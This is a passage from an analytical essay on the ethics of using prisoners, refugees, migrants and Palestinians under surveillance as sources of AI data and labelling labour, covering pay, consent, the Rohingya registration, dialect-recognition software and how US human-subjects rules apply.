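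Even good rules work only if someone notices when a prison breaks them. Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork, an Oxford University project that studies working conditions, told Min that problems at work may not easily come to public attention in a strictly regulated environment. Lehtiniemi also wanted close monitoring of any AI work in prisons. A more direct safeguard would be to let labellers skip any text that disturbs them, without losing the day's pay.

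The Metroc work was still going on when Min reported on it, about two years after it started, but it is unclear whether it continued into 2026. Officials said other Nordic and European countries had asked Finland for advice, which does not show that any of them has prisoners labelling data.

The Finnish programme was never likely to become large. Finland has only about 3,000 people in closed prisons, and Lehtiniemi told Min that companies needing a lot of Finnish data would have to look elsewhere. Metroc's own staff, including Virnala, did some of the labelling. Language models have also improved so much since 2022 that many could probably answer Metroc's questions without the prisoners' help.

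### A fair price for captive work

Euronews reported that prisoners in Finland earn €4.62 for three hours of data labelling, which readers could reasonably find shocking. Setting their pay poses the same dilemma the National Commission faced over drug trials on prisoners, where high pay could be an undue inducement and low pay could be exploitation.

The gap between free volunteers' pay and prisoners' pay could be large, as it was at Eli Lilly. Prisoners came to the company's hospital unit in Indianapolis from a reformatory 30 miles away and could stay up to three months.

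| | Per day | For 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Free volunteer | $7 | $630 |
| Prisoner | $3 | $270 |
| Difference | $4 | $360 |

If Lilly had paid everyone the free volunteer's rate, as the commission suggested, the extra $360 would have gone to the shared fund, the prisoner's savings or his family.

In a prison of 1,000 men, the $360 paid into the shared fund for each research subject comes to 36 cents per man. But if 100 men a year took part, the fund would receive $36,000, enough to raise wages slightly. John Irwin, a sociologist who wrote a paper for the commission, wanted to use the money for this. His plan could gradually ease the dilemma, because as wages in the prison workshops rose, companies could pay research subjects more without making research unusually tempting.

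Roy Branson, the ethicist who wanted a moratorium on prison research, objected that a committee in charge of such a fund could manipulate and coerce prisoners. Every man who turned down a 90-day study would cost the fund $360, and the other prisoners might pressure him to take part.

Saving the money for the prisoner's release does little to reduce the inducement if he will be out soon. To qualify for Lilly's hospital unit, a prisoner generally needed a date for parole or a parole hearing, so he might not have had to wait long for his $360. If the money goes to his family instead, he may find it harder to refuse than money for himself, for example if his wife is behind with the rent.

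All of these arrangements take away the company's discount, though none removes the inducement completely. At Lilly's unit the inducement may not have been much of a problem, because prisoners who qualified could sometimes get other work-release jobs, which generally paid more than the $3 and gave them more freedom. A higher rate was unlikely to overwhelm the judgement of men who had those options.

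The argument for a low wage is weaker still for labelling, because reading about building permits carries little risk. A high wage could cause other problems, since prisoners who work in the laundry would resent it and officials could hand out the best jobs as favours. But the prison could deal with these problems by rotating the labelling jobs or using part of the money to raise everyone's wages.

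Vainu's arrangement looks a little like the commission's proposal. Vainu paid the agency about what the same task would have cost on Mechanical Turk, and the agency decided how much the prisoners got. Vainu could therefore say it was getting no discount.

Mechanical Turk was the wrong comparison. The commission's test was what a company would have to pay to recruit people who were not prisoners. Vainu had gone to the prisons because it couldn't find enough Finnish readers on Mechanical Turk, so pay rates there didn't show what Finnish readers outside prison would accept.

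Chen cites research that found a median wage of $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk. If the prisoners worked at a typical speed, a three-hour session would have cost Vainu about $6, or a little over €5 at the time, of which the prisoner got roughly €4.26. This crude estimate suggests that the agency wasn't keeping a large share, and that the prisoners' pay was low mainly because Vainu paid little for the work.

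Pia Puolakka, who managed the prison service's digital projects, defended the pay by pointing out that prisoners don't have to buy food or pay for housing. That is a fair reason for a prisoner to take home less than a free worker, but not for the company to pay less. Taxpayers pay for the food and housing, so any saving should go to taxpayers or the prisoners.

If a student in Helsinki would do the labelling for €12 an hour, the company would pay €36 for a three-hour session under the commission's scheme. If the prisoner still received €4.62, the remaining €31.38 could go to the fund, his savings or his family. Since the work is safe, he could also receive more of the €36 in cash.

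At €36 a session, the company might well hire the student, and the prisoner would then lose a job he may have preferred to packaging. If officials think the work is valuable rehabilitation, they might reasonably lower the price to keep it, but they should then admit that they are subsidising a private company.

### Refugees in Bulgaria, Lebanon and Kenya

Humans in the Loop, which began in Bulgaria, trains people affected by conflict and gives them labelling work. The News International's *Digital lifeline for refugees in Bulgaria* describes one of its workers, Sara Faizi, a single mother from Afghanistan who had been an operations manager at a bank branch. She arrived in Bulgaria in 2018 with two children, no contacts and no knowledge of the language. She couldn't take an ordinary job because she had to look after the children, but she could label data at home, and she found the work easy.

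Fatma, a Syrian woman, left Aleppo at 17 and reached Finland with her family, but Finland deported them to Bulgaria because Bulgarian officials had taken their fingerprints first. By June 2019 she was 21 and living in a refugee camp in Sofia. She helped at her father's hairdressing salon in the camp and worked part-time for a data-labelling company that had recruited her there.

Recruiting in a camp isn't wrong in itself, and it may be the only way for people there to hear about a job. But the company finds workers there who have few other offers, as the drug companies did at Jackson. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025), which tells Fatma's story, raises another worry in its title, that a labeller may not know what the finished software will do. The men at Holmesburg were in far more danger, because they didn't know what the doctors were putting on their skin. Still, someone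 who has fled a war has good reason to care whether she is helping to build a weapon, and an employer could usually tell her.

Humans in the Loop's *2025 Social Impact Report* puts its workers' total earnings for the year at €238,700 across five countries. The average was €1,421 per active annotator, which implies about 168 annotators.

That is about €118 a month. A Finnish prisoner paid €4.62 for a three-hour session on 250 days of the year would earn €1,155. So the average refugee in the programme earned only about a quarter more than the prisoner, and had to pay for food and housing.

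This comparison doesn't show that the hourly pay was low. Earning €1,421 works out to over €14 an hour for 100 hours of work, but to the same rate as in the Finnish prisons for about 920 hours. Labelling work often comes in short projects, so many annotators may have worked only part of the year. The company could settle this by publishing the hours worked. Fairwork (2025) has also evaluated the company, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on its own reporting.

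Roukaya al-Hammada, a Syrian who has lived in Lebanon as a refugee since 2014, leads one of Humans in the Loop's labelling teams and sits on its advisory board for beneficiaries. In *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks* (2024), she describes financial insecurity, bureaucratic barriers and psychological strain among Syrian labellers in Lebanon. She asks for investment in refugees and help with the difficulties of remote work. Her report is partly a personal account, so it can't establish how common these problems are, but her criticism is more credible because someone in her position might be expected to present the work favourably.

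Limits on where refugees may live and work can matter as much as the wage. Kenya hosts more than 864,000 refugees and asylum seekers, most of them in camps or a settlement beside one. According to *PROSPECTS Partnership* (2025), a fact sheet from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the country restricted their movement and access to jobs for decades. The agency thinks that a 2021 law and a government plan launched in March 2025 changed this approach. But in September 2025 the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC 2025) still described refugees' freedom of movement as restricted to the Kakuma and Dadaab camps, where there was little work.

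Online work can reach people who aren't allowed to leave a camp, so it may help them more than it would help anyone else. But the same restriction gives the buyer bargaining power, because a camp resident can't take a better job in Nairobi. And where refugees need a permit to work, those without one may be afraid to report an employer who doesn't pay.

SciDev.Net's *Human-led AI opens tech jobs for refugees* (2026) describes two organisations that try to get refugees better remote work. Na'amal launched an agency in 2024 that recruits skilled refugees for technology projects, and EqualReach matches teams of refugees with clients in fields such as IT and design. Most of this work requires more skill than labelling. Lorraine Charles, who runs Na'amal, said that digital training for refugees had grown quickly but formal paid work had not kept pace. Training may also fail to lead to jobs in Finland,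 where much of the case for prison labelling rests on the skills it is supposed to teach.

The same article quotes Sabina Dewan of the JustJobs Network, who sees a benefit in platforms that let migrants deal directly with employers and avoid dishonest middlemen. But she warns that workers who find jobs this way can be helpless when something goes wrong, especially if an AI system handles complaints.

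### What it costs to refuse

Finnish prisoners generally have to work or take vocational training, but they can choose something other than labelling. Most prisoners in the programme lose very little by refusing to label data, since someone who switches to the laundry earns about as much and still has a bed and three meals.

Refusing the work may be harder for the prisoners whom the administrators considered ideal for it. If a sex offender can't safely enter the workshop, labelling may be the only job he can get, and turning it down could mean spending those hours in a cell. The prisoners who gain most from the programme would probably find it hardest to leave.

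A refugee in Sofia has no guard to answer to and can stop labelling at any time. But if labelling pays for her food, stopping may hurt her far more than it would hurt most of the Finnish prisoners. A refugee in a camp she can't leave both needs the money and can't go elsewhere to earn it.

The title of al-Hammada's report describes the kind of constrained choice that the National Commission wanted to protect prisoners from. Taking the work away wouldn't protect refugees, because it would leave them with even less money. Letting them take other jobs would help much more and would also make it safer for them to complain about a bad employer.

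American prisoners are in a different position from Finnish ones. A man whose only other choice is a prison job at a few cents an hour could find it very hard to give up labelling that paid for calls to his children, even if the work was boring or upsetting.

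## Data from refugees, migrants and people under occupation

A refugee who labels images for a company at least knows she is doing the work and gets paid for it. Governments and aid agencies also ask refugees and migrants for fingerprints, face images and voice samples, which people provide because their food, shelter or legal status depends on it. An occupying army can record people's phone calls without telling them or asking their permission.

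Collecting face images, like taking prisoners' voiceprints, doesn't necessarily involve training AI. Refugees' data helped to build AI only if a developer trained or tested a system on it, and evidence of this is scarcer than one might expect from the criticism of biometric registration.

### Registering for aid

Since 2016 more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, have fled or been driven into Bangladesh. In June 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began a joint registration of those living in the camps. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) describes the process, which by UNHCR's account went roughly like this:

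1. A refugee goes to a registration centre, where a field officer asks about family, home village and relatives abroad and types the answers into a computer.
2. Staff take fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph.
3. The officer asks whether UNHCR may share the data with organisations that provide aid in Bangladesh. He then asks whether Myanmar's government may also have the data, so that it can assess whether the family is eligible to return.
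4. The refugee receives a printed receipt in English, with a box marked "yes" or "no" for sharing with Myanmar.
5. Bangladesh issues a "Smart Card" to everyone over 12. Refugees need the card to get food, health care and other services.

Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent the names of at least 830,000 refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled, with biometric and other data on each person. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people. UNHCR did not draw up the lists, but it acknowledged that the data sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration.

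The dispute is mainly about the second question in step 3. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that nobody had asked them this question. Staff had told them to register for the card, and they gave their data for that purpose. One man looked at his receipt on the way back to his tent and saw that an officer had ticked "yes" for him. He was one of only three in the group who could read English. The one refugee who remembered the question said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

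UNHCR disagreed with almost all of this. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), the agency said that staff had asked the question about Myanmar separately and expressly. It also said that counsellors had explained the exercise in the refugees' own languages, that staff had confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused still got the same aid as everyone else.

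The 24 refugees interviewed were not representative of the camps, because Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, compared with about 5 percent of the people on Bangladesh's lists. Refugees who went into hiding after finding their names on such a list may well remember the registration as a trick. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on memory. The receipts were in English. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees beforehand, and the agency conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. In November 2018 a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation", though the agency later complained that Reuters had quoted him selectively.

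UNHCR said that the vast majority of refugees had consented, but it did not say how many refused. If thousands refused to share their data and still got their cards, that would suggest refugees had a real choice. But some Rohingya had protested against the registration in late 2018, partly because they feared it would lead to forced returns, so it is hard to believe that people understood the question if almost nobody refused.

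By mid-2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, and UNHCR's monitoring had identified no harm from the data sharing. Yet all 21 people cleared for return told Human Rights Watch that they had left their huts and hidden in other camps. One family said security forces had threatened to bulldoze their hut. Monitoring that counts only forced returns would not record these threats or people going into hiding.

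If UNHCR's account is right, refugees lost nothing by refusing, so UNHCR coerced nobody under the definition used for prisoners. But a refugee who wrongly believes that she will lose her rations feels the same pressure as one who will. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted officials to collect data for repatriation in a separate exercise and keep it behind a firewall. This seems a better remedy than a longer explanation at the same desk, because someone who already has her card can see that she won't lose it by refusing.

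There is no evidence that anyone trained AI on the Rohingya data. The case is relevant because it is the best-documented example of what happens to consent for a secondary use when the official requesting it also controls access to food. A tick box for AI training on that form would probably have worked no better than the one for sharing data with Myanmar.

### Migrant children's faces

Children's faces change quickly, so face recognition software may fail to match a photograph of a girl of four with one taken when she is ten. To improve the software, a developer needs pictures of the same children at different ages. In August 2024 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was looking into doing this with migrant children, and attributed the plan to John Boyd, an assistant director of the department's biometrics office. DHS then denied that it planned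 to use face recognition data on children under 14. NBC 7 San Diego had repeated the story in *US exploring using facial recognition on migrant children at Mexico border*, which now carries a correction recording the denial.

The office did have a project on ageing faces. *An Operator's Perspective* (Graves, 2023), a set of slides from a deputy assistant director there, listed "craniofacial structural progression" among its main initiatives. The aim was to find out which biometrics to collect, and how often, for the best performance. The slides contain nothing about children or the Mexican border, and nobody has shown that the office used any migrant child's photograph to study how faces age.

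The government has since allowed itself to collect many more such photographs. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection rule that took effect on December 26, 2025, removed the age limits on photographing foreigners who enter or leave the country. In autumn 2025, DHS also proposed dropping age limits on the biometrics it collects from people connected with applications for immigration benefits, The National Law Review reported.

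Some members of the public objected that young children cannot consent to a face scan and that officials should ask their parents. The border agency replied that it asks for parental consent only in voluntary programmes, such as trusted traveller schemes. American citizens can decline the photograph, and if they don't, the agency deletes it within 12 hours of confirming their identity. Foreign children cannot decline, and DHS keeps some records for up to 75 years.

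Officials conceded that a child's photograph becomes less useful over time. Their solution was to photograph children more often, which is reasonable for checking passports. It will also produce dated pictures of the same children as they grow up, which would be useful to a developer studying how faces age. U.S. Customs and Border Protection justified the photographs as a way to check identity and protect children, because adults have sometimes posed as the parents of unrelated children, but neither reason extends to using the pictures to develop software.

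Outsiders can't find out whose faces trained the software now in use. When commenters asked about the training data, the agency said the information was proprietary. It has published estimates that the system correctly matches at least 98 percent of travellers and wrongly accepts 0.02 percent. But the agency's accuracy targets apply to travellers covered by the old regulations, which exempted children under 14. If the estimates cover the same travellers, they are a poor guide to how the software performs on young children.

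When a match fails, someone usually looks at the child's passport. The agency has processed more than 35 million children under 14 since the 2019 fiscal year. If the software had failed on 2 percent of them, officers would have made about 700,000 extra manual checks, which would be a nuisance but rarely a disaster. Repeated failures on children from one country would be more serious. The agency reports no measurable differences by age, sex or nationality in its own data.

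There is better evidence that DHS has supplied migrants' photographs for other technical work. According to Graves, his office gave NIST about 150 million images to help develop a quality standard for face photographs. That is more than five times the size of NIST's main mugshot collection. The office's database holds records on more than 300 million people, including citizens and foreigners, with and without criminal histories. The border agency also confirms that NIST used its data to study how face recognition errors differ between groups.

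So photographs that people supplied to travel or immigrate have very probably helped researchers measure and improve face recognition. As with the mugshots, part of this work is in the interest of the people photographed, because poor pictures cause mistakes. It is unknown whether the 150 million images included young children or any company trained a product on them.

### Dialect tests for asylum applicants

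Many people who ask for asylum in Germany have no passport, so the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has to work out where they come from. In 2017 it introduced digital tools for this. Scheel, who studied the system, describes tools that analyse data from applicants' phones, transcribe names into the Latin alphabet and recognise dialects.

In the dialect test, an applicant speaks for about two minutes, and software estimates which language or dialect the applicant is speaking. The official deciding the case receives the result with the rest of the file. If doubts remain after the asylum interview, outside linguists may analyse a new, longer recording. Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker who arrived in 2019, recalls in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) being taken into a room full of screens that felt to him like a cybersecurity centre.

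In reply to a freedom of information request, BAMF (2022) wrote that most of the software's training data came from linguistic institutions that collect speech samples. It did not explain where the rest came from. This suggests that the software, which is used to assess asylum applicants, was trained mainly on recordings of other Arabic speakers. Those speakers may have agreed to help linguists without expecting an asylum office to use their recordings.

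German law requires the office to tell applicants before it records their speech for this purpose, but it doesn't require their agreement. An applicant who refused would have to worry about how her refusal looked to the official deciding her case.

The government reported that the software recognised Arabic dialects correctly 80 percent of the time in 2017 and 87 percent in 2023, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, puts the rate at up to 85 percent and says the training data was last checked in 2023. The office ran the test about 18,500 times in the first two years, mostly on Arabic speakers. If the 2017 rate applied to all these tests, roughly 3,700 results were wrong.

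A wrong result can make an honest applicant look like a liar before the interview starts, although it doesn't lead automatically to a rejection and a careful official might ignore it. Applicants may not know the software's result or the reason for it, so they can't easily explain that they grew up near a border or that their mother came from somewhere else.

Even a flawless dialect test would have limited value. One of the dialects the software recognises is Levantine Arabic, which people speak in Syria, Lebanon and Jordan. The software would give the same label to a Syrian, who might well have a claim to asylum, and a Jordanian who had none. It is more useful for catching an Egyptian who claims to be Syrian.

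The government argues that the test checks applicants' origins early, gives officials additional evidence, speeds up the procedure and reduces fraud. An honest applicant without papers could benefit if the software confirms her account. The strength of the government's argument depends on how many decisions the software improved and how many it made worse, which an overall recognition rate can't show.

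BAMF later extended the system to Persian, Dari and Pashto. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who called trying to tell them apart "probably pretty much hopeless". Clara Bünger, a member of the German parliament, seriously doubted that the software was an appropriate tool. Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania nevertheless joined a pilot project to include it in a common language test.

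Applicants in the early years were subject to the software's higher error rate. The office could have spent longer comparing the software's results with those of linguists, and shown them to the officials deciding cases only once the software worked better. Unlike the drug companies at Jackson, which could not test a drug without someone swallowing it, an asylum office can test its software without affecting anyone's claim.

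### Intercepted Palestinian conversations

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, trained a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, on phone calls and text messages it had intercepted in the occupied territories. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported this in the *Guardian* on March 6 in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, after a joint investigation with an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language outlet.

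The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Three anonymous Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already presented himself as the project's leader in a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024, where he said his team had set out to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". His lecture makes the basic story much harder to dismiss than if it rested on anonymous sources alone.

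One source put the training data at 100 billion words. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 11 million hours of talk, or roughly two hours for every Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza. The real amount per person is lower, because surveillance supplied only part of the words. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation reported that the model also learned Lebanese dialects. Even so, the unit could hardly have collected this much from suspects' calls alone.

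The army wanted ordinary conversations because existing models were trained on standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, and handled everyday speech poorly. Few transcripts of such speech exist online. A security source said that a call from someone saying they are waiting outside a school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training a model. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model for use on a closed military network. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, reservists who worked for companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft brought the expertise that the unit lacked.

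Securus probably used years of calls from Texas prisoners for much the same reason, but those prisoners at least hear a recording notice, while Palestinians get no notice for a particular call. Many Palestinians surely suspect that the army listens, but they can't know that a call about taking the children to school will help train its software.

The finished model is supposed to answer an officer's questions about particular people, such as whether two men have ever met. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it. Their evidence of harm comes from smaller language models already in use. Sources said these models picked out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation, and that commanders who knew no Arabic could read the translated messages and choose people to arrest. One source said a commander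 might simply want 100 arrests a month in his area.

The army's spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about the investigation because the information was sensitive. The spokesperson said only that the army uses such tools through "a rigorous process led by professionals", to make intelligence as accurate as possible.

Language models sometimes produce false information, and a made-up meeting between two men could put one of them in prison. But several of the intelligence sources were more worried about the number of arrests. Israel can hold Palestinians in the West Bank for six months at a time without charge or trial, on evidence they never see, and a vague suspicion is often enough. Under these rules, a model that correctly identifies everyone who has cursed the army on the phone could do more harm than one that misses half of them. Greater accuracy could likewise make the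 "Uyghur alarms" tested by Huawei and Megvii more harmful.

The Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and software that finds plans for another attack among millions of messages could save many lives. That is a serious argument for the army's position, although its spokesperson didn't make it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the reporters that an analyst with such a tool might notice threats that people miss. She also expected it to draw false connections, some with very serious consequences.

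This argument justifies searching suspects' calls much better than it justifies training on everyone's. A model must learn ordinary speech before it can understand a suspect's, but the army could have paid willing speakers to record conversations, as linguistic institutions do, and used the recordings to adapt an existing model. The result might have been worse, since no such project would produce anything like 100 billion words. The difference in quality may have been large enough to matter for security, but the army has published nothing that would allow anyone to judge.

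Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* summarises a later investigation based on leaked documents and 11 sources. The investigation reported that, from 2022, Unit 8200 used Microsoft's cloud service to store recordings of millions of calls that Palestinians made each day. Microsoft said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to keep there. In September 2025 the company announced that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The recordings would make excellent training data, but the reporting does not show that Unit 8200 used them for the language model.

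### Are these experiments?

Several scholars describe the use of new technology on refugees and migrants as experimentation. In 2002, UNHCR began scanning the irises of Afghans returning home from Pakistan to stop people from collecting its return grant twice. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen objected in *Experimentation in Humanitarian Locations* (2015) that nobody knew how well the technology would work on such a scale, and that a false match could make an honest family look like cheats and lose the grant.

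Mirca Madianou's *The Biometric Assemblage* (2019) focuses more on who gains. Companies can test and advertise their products and governments get data, while the refugees have little say. Petra Molnar's *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020) makes a related argument about borders, where governments can test systems on people who have few practical ways to challenge them.

The word "experiment" fits the German dialect test fairly well. The office used software known to have a high error rate on people who could not easily refuse, and improved it over the following years. The word fits the Rohingya registration badly, because fingerprints and iris scans were established technology by 2018. The refugees were afraid of what Myanmar would do with accurate data about them, and more careful testing of the scanners would not have made them safer. In the Israeli case, people's private conversations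 were used to build a new system, so Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, had good grounds for telling +972 Magazine that Palestinians were subjects in a laboratory. But the main danger to them is arrest, which would remain even if the model were thoroughly tested and worked perfectly.

Aid agencies answer critics like Jacobsen by pointing to the benefits of registration for refugees. UNHCR says registration helps staff find people with special needs and keep families together or reunite them. Most Rohingya had no official papers showing that they came from Myanmar. The Smart Card gave them valid identification, with a written commitment that nobody should force them back. A healthy man who took a trial drug at Jackson got no comparable benefit from the research itself.

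These benefits justify only the uses of data that produce them. The card could protect a refugee in Bangladesh without her thumbprint being sent to Myanmar. To check for double claims, the agency must compare new claimants with its own register, but it does not need to pass the images to a software developer. Human Rights Watch accepted that Bangladesh needed some personal data to issue identity documents, but was less sure that it needed faces and fingerprints.

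The argument about fraud also depends on numbers that agencies should publish. Suppose 100,000 people in a camp claim food, and 1,000 of them try to claim twice. An iris scanner catches 900 of them but wrongly turns away one in every 1,000 honest people, which is 99 people. The camp saves 900 rations. The 99 lose a few minutes if staff can overrule the scanner on the spot, but they go without rations for a month if an appeal takes that long.

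## Which rules reach data taken from captive people

American rules protecting research subjects apply only to research, so officials who describe a new practice as ordinary prison management or police work usually don't need a review board's approval. The distinction between research and ordinary practice was already causing problems in federal prisons in the 1970s.

### The START programme

In September 1972 the Federal Bureau of Prisons began sending aggressive prisoners to its Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training (START) programme at its medical centre in Springfield, Missouri. Oliver (1974) recorded in the federal court decision *Clonce v. Richardson* that nobody told the men they were being considered for the programme or gave them a chance to object. Staff watched the men continuously and listened to their conversations to judge whether they had earned more privileges.

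According to GAO's *Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 report by Congress's auditors, staff marked each man "acceptable" or "unacceptable" every day in twelve areas, from personal hygiene to work. A man who completed the programme in nine months would have received more than 3,000 marks.

START resembled an experiment because it used a new technique, a small group of subjects and daily measurements. The New York Review of Books called it "an experimental program" while it was still running, but the bureau called it a "demonstration project". The bureau's director, Norman Carlson, told Congress that virtually every programme in the bureau aimed to change behaviour. He had a point, because if every attempt to improve prisoners' behaviour counted as research, a warden would need a review board's approval to open a classroom.

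The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research thought the problem extended well beyond START. It found that new rehabilitation practices often had many features of behavioural research but were "seldom introduced as such", and generally had no plan for review or evaluation as research.

The bureau closed START in March 1974, but Judge John Oliver still ruled on it that July because the bureau intended to run similar programmes. He held that a prisoner was entitled to a hearing before the transfer, because it greatly changed his living conditions, whether officials labelled the programme a treatment or a punishment. The ruling did not give prisoners a right to refuse. Oliver wrote that a prisoner "may not have a constitutional right to prevent such experimentation".

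By the end, seven of the 19 participants had returned to the general prison population. GAO, which counted 23 participants rather than 19, found that the bureau had never fully assessed the results. This was poor management, but it also made START look less like research, because research involves trying to learn something. The distinction between research and other programs therefore rewards carelessness, since an agency that tries an idea on prisoners may have to go before a review board only if it studies the outcome.

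AI developers are in a similar position. A university team that publishes a paper on detecting threats in prison calls is plainly doing research, but a company that uses the same recordings to build a product and publishes nothing can reasonably argue that it isn't.

### The American tests

Two sets of federal rules could protect captive people whose data go into AI: the Common Rule, and Subpart C, which adds protections for prisoners. The tests run roughly in this order:

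1. There must be a federal trigger. The Code of Federal Regulations' *To what does this policy apply?* limits the rule to research "conducted, supported or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted it.
2. The activity must be research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) requires "a systematic investigation" whose purpose is "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
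3. No exclusion may apply. The current rule leaves out legally authorised work by or for a criminal justice agency "solely for criminal justice or criminal investigative purposes", and also leaves out national security operations.
4. The work must involve a living person, either through direct contact or through private information that lets the researcher readily identify them.
5. For Subpart C, the person must also be a prisoner. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* covers anyone "involuntarily confined or detained in a penal institution".
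6. The study must not qualify for an exemption.

Here is how three of the AI cases seem to fare. The answers marked "uncertain" are ones on which reasonable lawyers could disagree.

| Test | Texas call model | NIST's main mugshot test | ICE's proposed voice profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trigger | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Research | Uncertain | Yes | Uncertain |
| Free of exclusions | Uncertain | Probably | Probably not |
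| Identifiable private information | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Prisoner | Yes, while in custody | Mostly no | Depends on the facility |
| Free of exemptions | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| Likely result | No federal review | Little or no review | No review if ICE calls it operational |

### The Texas calls

The Texas call model does not meet the first test, since nobody has reported that federal research money funded it. Federal money for a prison would not meet the test either, because the money has to support the research itself.

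Universities often choose to apply the federal standards to privately funded studies. They could once promise the government that they would, but HHS, the federal health department, dropped that option when it revised the Common Rule, and federal officials no longer oversee those studies. A company with no university partner doesn't have to apply the standards.

A federal grant would change this. If the Justice Department funded a study of how well the Texas model detects smuggling, an older version of the Common Rule would apply, because the department never joined the 2018 revision, according to *Human Subjects Protection*, a guide from its research institute, NIJ. That older version has no Subpart C, but the department's main grant-making office has a policy of applying Subpart C to prisoners anyway, according to *Department of Justice Funded or Supported Research* (2026), a policy of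 the University of Arkansas's medical campus (UAMS).

Research inside federal prisons must also follow the Bureau of Prisons' rules. These ban medical experiments and pharmaceutical testing, and they bar researchers from disclosing information that identifies a participant, even as evidence in court, without that person's written consent. So a federal prisoner who tells a researcher about an old drug deal is much better protected than one who mentions it to his brother on the phone.

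If there were a federal trigger, the next dispute would be over whether the work counted as "research". The rule's definition expressly includes "research development, testing, and evaluation" and notes that some demonstration programmes may include research, a provision that would have helped the men in START. Securus could reply that it wanted a working product, not general knowledge. But when HHS explained another part of the rule, it treated a study as research if its findings apply to a whole group and not just to the people studied. A model that has learned how Texas prisoners talk about contraband arguably contains findings of that kind.

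Securus could also invoke the criminal justice exclusion. HHS wrote that this exclusion covers work the justice system needs to function, such as collecting DNA from people under arrest, but not studies of why people commit crimes. The rule limits the exclusion to activities done "solely" for criminal justice purposes. A prison that searches its own calls for an escape plan clearly qualifies, but a company that trains a model on those calls partly to win more contracts seems to have a second purpose. HHS's explanation is guidance, however, and doesn't bind courts and agencies as the rule itself does.

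The calls might not count as private either. Information about behaviour is private if people "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place", and a prisoner has just heard a notice that the system is recording him. Information can also be private if someone provided it for a specific purpose and reasonably expects that nobody will publish it, as with a medical record. A prisoner who tells his mother about his health expects that the prison can listen, but he surely doesn't expect anyone to broadcast the call. It is less clear whether he has "provided" anything to the prison for a specific purpose.

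Even if the rules fully applied, the callers might not be asked for their consent. A review board can waive consent for a low-risk study that researchers couldn't practicably do otherwise, and it would be hard to find everyone who phoned a Texas prisoner over seven years. But the board would have to decide whether the risk was low, which nobody outside the company has had to do so far.

### Mugshots without names

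NIST is a federal agency and testing software is research, so its mugshot work meets the first conditions for the rules to apply. It is less clear whether the people in the photographs count as human subjects.

The Common Rule protects only living people, so it never applied to the two collections that NIST gives to outside researchers, if the FBI was right that everyone in them had died. The people in Special Database 18 who were minors when police photographed them have no more protection than the adults.

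For living people, whether the rules apply depends largely on whether the data is coded. If the police label a photograph with a number and keep the list of names, a researcher who receives it may not be able to tell whose face it is. In *Determination for ITL Project# ITL-0002*, Romine (2015) applied this reasoning to tattoo images that the FBI had collected in its operations. He concluded that the research used coded data and did not involve human subjects. Romine directed the laboratory doing the research, which was not ideal even if he applied the guidance correctly.

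Coding makes more sense for a table of blood pressures than for a face. A good face search engine can often put a name to a photograph, so a mugshot may identify the person in it even if NIST has no list of names. The Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years. That review seems the right place to deal with the problem, since agencies can change their interpretation without writing a new rule.

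A broader interpretation wouldn't necessarily require consent. NIST's 2019 study of errors across racial groups used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to Privacy SOS, and NIST could not realistically have contacted them all. But a review board could have asked whether the study needed mugshots, who would hold copies and whether any children were included. Subpart C would add little, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which has not adopted it, and most people in the files were no longer in custody when NIST ran the tests.

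### An immigration detainee's voice

ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose version of the Common Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) has the same definition of research. A 2004 law also requires the department to follow the health department's research protections or equivalent ones, so Subpart C might apply to its research on prisoners.

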